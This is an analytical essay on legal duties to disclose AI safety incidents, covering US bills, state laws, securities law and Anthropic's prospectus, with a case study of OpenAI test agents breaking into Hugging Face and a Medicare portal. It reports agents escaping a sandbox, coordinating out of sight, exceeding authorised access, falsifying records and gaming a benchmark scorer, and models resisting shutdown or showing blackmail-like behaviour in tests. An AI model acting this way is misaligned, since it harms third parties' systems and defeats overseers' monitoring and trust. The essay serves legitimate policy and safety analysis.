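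Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would give developers a strong reason to explain the model's capabilities and safeguards in detail. But a duty tied to release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could help answer nearly all the safety questions, including how a company uses its models internally and what has gone wrong. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and lawyers for those harmed could then seek evidence through discovery. The main disadvantage is that most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

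A bipartisan bill that Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced in September would instead have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The FTC has long compared companies' claims with their records, so it is well placed to check written answers about training, safeguards and incidents. It is less suited to discovering a dangerous capability that the developer has missed. The bill's requirements need not be as narrow as consumer law's, since Congress can ask the FTC to enforce duties unrelated to advertising.

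Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This requirement would address internal use directly and show the federal government what role AI plays in research. It would reveal less about a finished model's dangers to the public, but it could provide the earliest warning of recursive self-improvement, which a report at release might describe months too late.

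A federal law could also replace the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal to copy the three state laws into federal law and bar states from making their own. OpenAI also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and having it measure recursive self-improvement. The three Commerce Department bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

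The usual argument for a single federal law is cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), which discusses a federal framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argues that any federal statute should override them. The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. Courts could also narrow these laws, because they require developers to publish judgments about risk, and the First Amendment may protect such judgments.

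For now, the patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome. The largest developers already publish frameworks and system cards, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's normal 15-day deadline. The objection will become stronger if more states pass their own versions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If one state defined an incident by deaths and another by near misses, a company would need two legal analyses while its engineers were still trying to contain the incident.

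The states have tried to reduce such conflicts themselves. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal requirements. In California, this applies to incident reporting, even if the federal rule requires no report to the state. A developer could therefore meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by reporting only to the federal government, and California's Office of Emergency Services might never receive the details.

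## Securities law: Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law, rather than any AI safety law, required this warning, because securities law makes companies disclose risks that could reduce the value of their shares.

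The Securities Act of 1933, passed after the 1929 stock market crash, lets a company sell a very risky investment as long as it tells the truth about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, and sends the company questions, but it does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Anthropic had to state on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

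### What investors must learn

Most of a prospectus describes the company's business, managers, contracts and accounts. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K also requires a section on risk factors, the "material factors" that make the shares "speculative or risky". Each risk needs its own heading. Risks that would apply to almost any company go at the end of the section, as Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* explains. The company does not have to estimate how likely each risk is.

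The test for what counts as material comes from *TSC v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available.

That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic Inc. had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger got less than they could have. The Court held that the importance of a possible event depends on its probability and magnitude, in light of everything the company does.

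A company that leaves a material fact out of its registration statement can owe investors large damages. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue over a false statement or an omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

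### The same accident with different losers

Suppose a developer expects a profit of $1 billion next year. There is a 2% chance that one of its AI agents will shut down a card payment network for a week, costing shops $5 billion. The shutdown would cost the developer $50 million in repairs and legal fees, whatever else happens.

If the developer has promised by contract to cover the shops' losses, the accident would cost it $5.05 billion. Its expected loss is 2% of that, or $101 million, which any reasonable investor would want to know about because it is about a tenth of the developer's profit.

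Without the contract, the shops probably couldn't recover anything, because American courts usually reject negligence claims from strangers who have lost income but suffered no injury or property damage. The developer's expected loss would fall to 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so it could reasonably leave the risk out of its prospectus.

The risk matters to investors again if the accident would anger people other than the shops. Suppose the accident, if it happened, would have an even chance of costing the developer a further $4 billion in lost customers and new regulation. The expected loss would then be $41 million.

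| What happens after the accident | Expected loss to shops before compensation | Expected loss to the developer | Share of its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer compensates the shops | $100 million | $101 million | 10.1% |
| The shops recover nothing | $100 million | $1 million | 0.1% |
| The shops recover nothing, but customers and regulators may react | $100 million | $41 million | 4.1% |

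NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarises the Court's approach as multiplying probability by magnitude, but the justices described balancing the two and set no percentage. An investor might well worry more about a small chance of ruin than the average loss suggests. Still, the shops would lose the same amount in every row, and the accident is material only to the extent that the developer would pay for it.

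What a developer must disclose also depends on its size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns more than $100 billion a year, so an expected loss of $41 million would be trivial to it. It could leave out an AI accident that a smaller developer would have to disclose, even if both accidents harmed the same number of people.

Securities law also limits how much a harm can count, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid, which was $83 a share in Anthropic's offering. An accident that bankrupted the company would cause them the same financial loss as one that killed everyone. The State of AI, in a commentary written before the filing, argued that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

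### Public and private developers

A private company has to disclose very little of this to the public. It can sell shares to funds and wealthy investors, who negotiate for information in confidence. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which showed a net loss of $60.4 billion, became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting rather than a filing.

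Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had law firms preparing an offering by September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

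Companies can keep early drafts of a prospectus from the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, almost five months before it published any version. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reported in September that Reuters had seen an early version with 80 pages on risk. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers, but no sooner than 20 business days after its review ends. In Anthropic's case, these might show whether officials asked for more detail about safety incidents.

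Another company's filing can also reveal a developer's secrets. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that Anthropic's contract for computing power from xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, first appeared in SpaceX's documents.

### Four days to report a cyber incident

Once a company is public, it must publish its accounts and any material changes in its risks every quarter. It must report some events much faster, including material cybersecurity incidents under an SEC rule that took effect in December 2023. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days to publish the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. It can omit technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can delay the report to protect national security or public safety.

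If hackers stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the company would probably have to report the theft, because a competitor could use the model to win Anthropic's customers. The public would learn of the theft sooner under this law for investors than under SB 53, which requires no report of a theft until someone is hurt. However, as with a breach report under the GDPR, Anthropic would not have to explain what the thieves could do with the model.

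The rule suits escaped AI agents less well. It covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems, or conducted through them, that endanger those systems or the information on them. If an agent damages someone else's network but not the developer's, the developer may have no cyber incident to report. The victim would have to report one if it were a public company and the damage were material to its investors. The developer might still have to mention the attack in its next quarterly report if lawsuits seemed likely.

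### What Anthropic told its investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They contain about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's original prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It discloses that its models have tried to resist shutdown and shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. An evaluator would also want to know how often the models behaved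 this way and in what kind of test. OpenAI's system card for o1 gave a frequency, but Anthropic's warning does not.

The prospectus also covers Anthropic's internal use of its models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If the models misbehaved, they could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or the training of future models.

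Regulators in the EU and California receive reports on internal use confidentially, if at all. Investors have a stake in whether the company's own code is sound, so a warning about it belongs in a public document. But the phrase "large and growing" is much less informative than a percentage.

Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. It also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. The warning does not include an uplift study to support the first statement, or the threshold at which Anthropic would hold a model back. A safety researcher would look for both, but Item 105 does not require either.

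The prospectus is more specific about past incidents. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Some of this was already public, since the company had acknowledged that its models hacked three organisations.

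The prospectus is probably most informative about Anthropic's finances. Mills reports computing commitments of $750 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in cash. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand for Claude, and a missed payment could trigger other defaults. These commitments matter for safety because a company with such large bills needs revenue from new models, which would make a long pause in development very expensive.

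Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The prospectus therefore presents both success and failure at recursive self-improvement as risks to the business. That is reasonable in a document for shareholders, but people who own no shares have much more to fear from success than from failure.

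The legal disclosures include a dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's wider safety positions as a risk because they could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

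The prospectus also explains who could stop a dangerous but profitable project. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, even though it also owns a frontier developer and filed under the same law. This suggests that a company's own choices affect how much it discloses. But AI is Anthropic's whole business and only part of SpaceX's, so the same AI accident could be material to Anthropic and not to SpaceX. The length of the risk factors is also a bad measure of danger, since those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words.

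### Why prospectuses overwarn

Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk that later materialises, while warning of a risk that never does only adds an unnecessary paragraph. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (Eth and Greer, 2024) explains that many companies include pages of risks because they believe this reduces their exposure to lawsuits.

Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue a public company over a forecast that proved wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, so a company going public has to rely on an older rule made by judges. Under that rule, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes it, a forecast with a suitable warning "bespeaks caution", so investors should not have taken it as a promise. This gives the company's lawyers another reason to add warnings.

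The SEC has tried to shorten these lists. When it amended Item 105 in 2020, it hoped that companies would include fewer generic risks, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic still wrote 69,800 words, which suggests that fear of lawsuits has more influence than the SEC's encouragement.

A long list of risks without probabilities can mislead readers even if every item is true. The list in Anthropic's prospectus ranges from human extinction to the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres. Anthropic often ends a warning by saying that the event could adversely affect its business, so readers cannot tell which dangers the company's own experts take most seriously.

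Those experts have been much blunter elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, though he considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others. Mowshowitz complains about the passive voice and thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger. He seems right about this sentence, since a reader could not tell from it that the chief executive is among those concerned, or how concerned he is.

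The share price does not show whether investors took the warnings seriously. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, but even people who believe that AI might kill everyone have little financial reason to avoid the shares, because all their other investments would be worthless too if it did.

One legal principle does encourage companies to be specific. A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet did not disclose the bug at first and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million.

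Federal appeals courts disagree about when such warnings create liability, but Anthropic's lawyers appear to have been careful, writing that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A safety researcher can learn more from this acknowledgment that safeguards have already been circumvented than from several pages about what may happen.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

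Even a private company must not lie to its investors. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines completed nearly all of the purchases by hand.

The SEC had settled with a public company, Presto Automation, three months earlier. Presto sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders and said it removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

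Shareholders also bring cases. In 2025 an Apple investor sued the company, alleging that it had overstated how soon it could release a more capable, AI-based version of its assistant Siri.

In all these cases the complaint was that the AI did less than the company claimed. Safety researchers often worry that a model can do more than its developer admits, but shareholders rarely complain about that.

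False assurances about safety can also lead to a securities case. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although the SEC found that it already knew of a safety problem with the flight control software. A second crash followed, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors. If an accident caused an AI developer's share price to collapse, its earlier descriptions of its safeguards, including those it wrote for customers, could receive the same scrutiny.

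### Risks to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms to other people appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and says nothing about people losing skills because they depend on it.

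In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst asked about AI models going rogue treated it as an operational risk that could reach investors as legal liability and tighter regulation. Anthropic similarly warns that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt Anthropic's business. Even some critics of the share sale focus on harm to investors. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for instance, warned of the threat to Americans' retirement savings.

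Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An evaluator would learn much more about safeguards from this statement than from another warning that they might fail.

Some of his examples do not help his case, though, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Anthropic was not responsible for either, so even a prospectus written for the public might leave them out. He also argues that harm to other people could eventually cost Anthropic's shareholders money. If that is likely enough, the harm is already material and belongs in the existing prospectus. The better reason for a second document is to disclose harm that never costs the company anything, like the shops' uncompensated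 losses.

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond what the company could pay, while its shareholders would lose no more than their investment.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report on this at least every two years, but the report goes to shareholders. Chakravorti adds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than its results.

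The prospectus's great advantage over a voluntary statement is that people can sue over it. Anthropic's directors and banks therefore had strong reasons to have it checked, probably more carefully than anything else the company has published. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Ortutay, praised American markets for making companies explain their risks clearly. Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks at greater length in a separate Risk Report, but nobody can bring a Section 11 claim over an error in that report.

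This checking works well for contracts, debts, voting rights and past break-ins, since lawyers can compare what the company wrote with its records. They are less able to judge whether a biology test brought out a model's full abilities. They also have little to check in a statement that models "could provide meaningful assistance" to someone building a weapon, because almost no test result would prove it false.

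Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A private developer with the same worry can say less, but a company selling shares to the public can also get into legal trouble for leaving a risk out. Anthropic's 93 pages suggest that it considered omitting risks more dangerous than disclosing them.

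## One incident under every law: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can hack. Each agent had to break into software supplied for the test and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

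The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

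### Who told whom, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | JFrog, a software company | A flaw in its software that agents had exploited inside OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | A break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | Its responsibility for the break-in |
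| 28 July | OpenAI | The public | Use of four accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | The public | A 23-page technical account, with contributions from OpenAI |
| 5 August | OpenAI | A security conference | The agents' message board and activity since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | The public | Two reports, of 37 and 91 pages |

Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

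OpenAI had missed several warnings before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The public learned of these warnings in August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

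OpenAI's first public account made its monitoring look better than it was. In its 21 July post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's August technical report shows that the team's alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. The July post was preliminary, so the omissions may have been unintentional, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents during the break-in.

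California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which then confirmed that the same credentials had come up in its own investigation. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

### Which duties applied

| Body of law | Question | Answer in early December | Status |
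|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Did the agents expose personal data? | They took some users' credentials, but the effect on customers is unclear | Unknown |
| Consumer protection | Did OpenAI mislead a consumer? | California says it misled the public about its testing | Disputed |
| EU product safety | Did the AI Act cover the test? | OpenAI reported the break-in, but the research exemption may apply | Disputed |
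| SB 53 | Was it a critical safety incident? | The state office that receives the reports says no | Settled in practice |
| Securities | Did OpenAI or Hugging Face have to tell investors? | No, because neither was a public company | Settled |
| Copyright | Did anyone have to disclose copied works? | No | Settled |

The credentials the agents used to get into Hugging Face belonged to its users, who had accidentally exposed them online. A credential linked to someone's account is probably personal data under the GDPR. The agents also copied a few rows from private datasets, which might have contained anything from test questions to names. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

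Breach laws mainly require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, so Hugging Face had to make any report. At the time, it did not know whose agents had attacked it and could not have explained why they did. Outsiders cannot tell whether it notified a data protection authority, because authorities do not have to publish such notices. A regulator might argue that OpenAI became responsible for any personal data its agents copied, but this would be an unusual use of the law.

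Consumer law penalises false assurances about safety, but it did not require OpenAI's post of 21 July or any of its later reports. The warnings in May and June matter because an assurance that OpenAI tested models in isolation is easier to attack if the company gave it after its staff had seen an agent reach the internet. The court in San Francisco has not yet decided whether anyone was likely to be misled.

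The EU's rules are harder to apply because two models took part. The AI Act exempts research on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI can argue that this exemption covers the model that did most of the hacking, an internal research model it never meant to release. The exemption applies less clearly, if at all, to a test of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun to release that model's family in June.

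The break-in may also not have been a "serious incident" under the Act, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. If the code of practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, it probably ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, so the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the attack would not have counted towards the deadline.

### California's threshold

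California has given the clearest answer on whether the break-in had to be reported. At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in plainly falls outside three of the law's four types of critical safety incident. Nobody stole the weights of OpenAI's models, OpenAI's loss of control injured no one, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

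The fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and the evaluation, ExploitGym, is designed to elicit hacking.

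OpenAI has a better argument than the exclusion. The falsifications that METR saw were small trials, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not people. The law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. So the emergency office may well be right, but Snow gave its view 16 days before METR published the most relevant evidence.

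An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the break-in more clearly. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one of the amendments that weakened the bill limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would also have covered the break-in.

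OpenAI now wants the law to apply to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company would have developers monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research network on 19 July or the message board in May. Safety researchers would want to know about those two events as well, because they came before or alongside harm to someone else.

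### Investors and copyright owners

OpenAI and Hugging Face were private companies, so neither had to report the incident to public shareholders. JFrog is listed on the Nasdaq, but the agents did not break into its systems, and the JFrog software OpenAI used ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's report calls another affected service only "Organization 1", so readers cannot check whether it is a public company. The agents used one customer's account there, which is unlikely to matter to investors.

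If OpenAI had been publicly traded, it would probably have had to disclose something. After the break-in, it paused some of its training and delayed its next major model, Astra, and investors would want to know about a delay to an important product. The takeover of its research network might also have counted as a cyber incident on its own systems. Anthropic described similar break-ins by its models in its prospectus three months later, because it was about to sell shares.

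Hugging Face might have a copyright claim, because code is a copyrighted work and the agents downloaded four private code repositories without permission. A lawsuit could bring out more evidence through discovery. But no copyright rule required OpenAI to tell anyone about the copying. The EU's public summary covers only material used to train a model, and these agents copied the code during a test.

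Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer published on 16 September, conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under US law to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific reporting rule. The best example comes from late May, before the break-in, when OpenAI's staff saw that an agent had reached the internet against the rules. No American disclosure law clearly required the company to tell anyone. Agents had already used exposed credentials that month to create a repository on Hugging Face, and a warning then could have given Hugging Face several weeks to prepare.

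### What OpenAI and METR published

Most of what the public knows about the agents therefore comes from documents that no law clearly required. These documents may not have been entirely voluntary, though. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Staying silent would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company was under heavy pressure from security researchers and the industry to share what it had learned.

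But OpenAI could have published a much shorter account, and it did not have to let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data after the researchers pointed out gaps.

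They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's public account from July, which had described the agents as intent on finding the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce any flag, but feared that the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. In its August post, OpenAI accepts much of this but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

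The difference matters to an evaluator because a model that steals answers will probably stop once it has them, but these agents already had the answers and then attacked another company to hide how they got them. The attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the takeover of its own network on 19 July. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the full report, lists other subjects outside the scope: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into other systems, and whether OpenAI investigated and responded properly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed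 "OpenAI's organizational failures".

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This assurance is useful because readers at least know that METR made that judgment.

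METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It needed them because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, and it warns that the AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers. The researchers knew while drafting that their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about losing invitations.

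The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and would prefer that independent researchers do this work or at least review it. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so a log at each company would show whether the Hugging Face attack was unusual in kind or only in scale.

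### What only the voluntary accounts answered

On three of the six safety questions, the public has learned about the internal research model only from what OpenAI published or let METR see.

The incident shows that a group of agents can have the dangerous capability to find unknown flaws in a real company's systems and exploit them without human direction. It does not show how often they would succeed against other companies.

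The evidence on behaviour is better, because METR could read the agents' reasoning. Some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked were a small minority. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, which suggests that the internal model was the greater danger. However, this share would also depend on how many agents were running each model.

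OpenAI disclosed that probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. It also thinks that agents learned to seek each other out because it had trained them to work in teams. Safety researchers could look for the same patterns in other models. No disclosure duty would have required OpenAI to publish this explanation.

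Answers to the remaining questions come from more than one source. OpenAI's accounts describe its weak monitoring, the conditions of the internal test and the sequence of failures, and California's complaint later added how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But no one outside OpenAI has checked some of its claims about safeguards. It reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. That is reassuring for customers, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and METR's agreement did not cover safeguards.

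Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also does not reproduce the prompt the company gave the agents. An evaluator would need the prompt to repeat the experiment, because agents told to succeed by any means could behave very differently from agents told to stay within the test.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took twelve weeks to notify the Australian government of an earlier incident there, which might seem a much easier case for disclosure law. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony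 Albanese made the breach public two weeks after that.

Personal data law is the obvious basis for a duty to report a break-in at a health insurer, but Australia's breach law probably did not apply to the Medicare incident if none of the files accessed identified anyone. The law requires organisations to notify the people affected and the privacy regulator when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The portal held statistics, and Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI also found no evidence that the model had reached individual records, though iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* says that the model did access "public and non-public files".

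Even if the files had contained patients' names, the law would have had the same weakness as at Hugging Face, because the duty to notify falls on the organisation that holds the information. Services Australia could not report a break-in it did not know about. OpenAI could find out about the break-in from its own records, but the duty did not apply to it because it did not hold Medicare's data.

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing its models' other activity and would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly, but it did not tell Services Australia for another six weeks. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health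 department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also quotes his complaint about the delay. The government was also partly responsible for how long the public waited. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence of delays in Canberra in officials' emails and texts.

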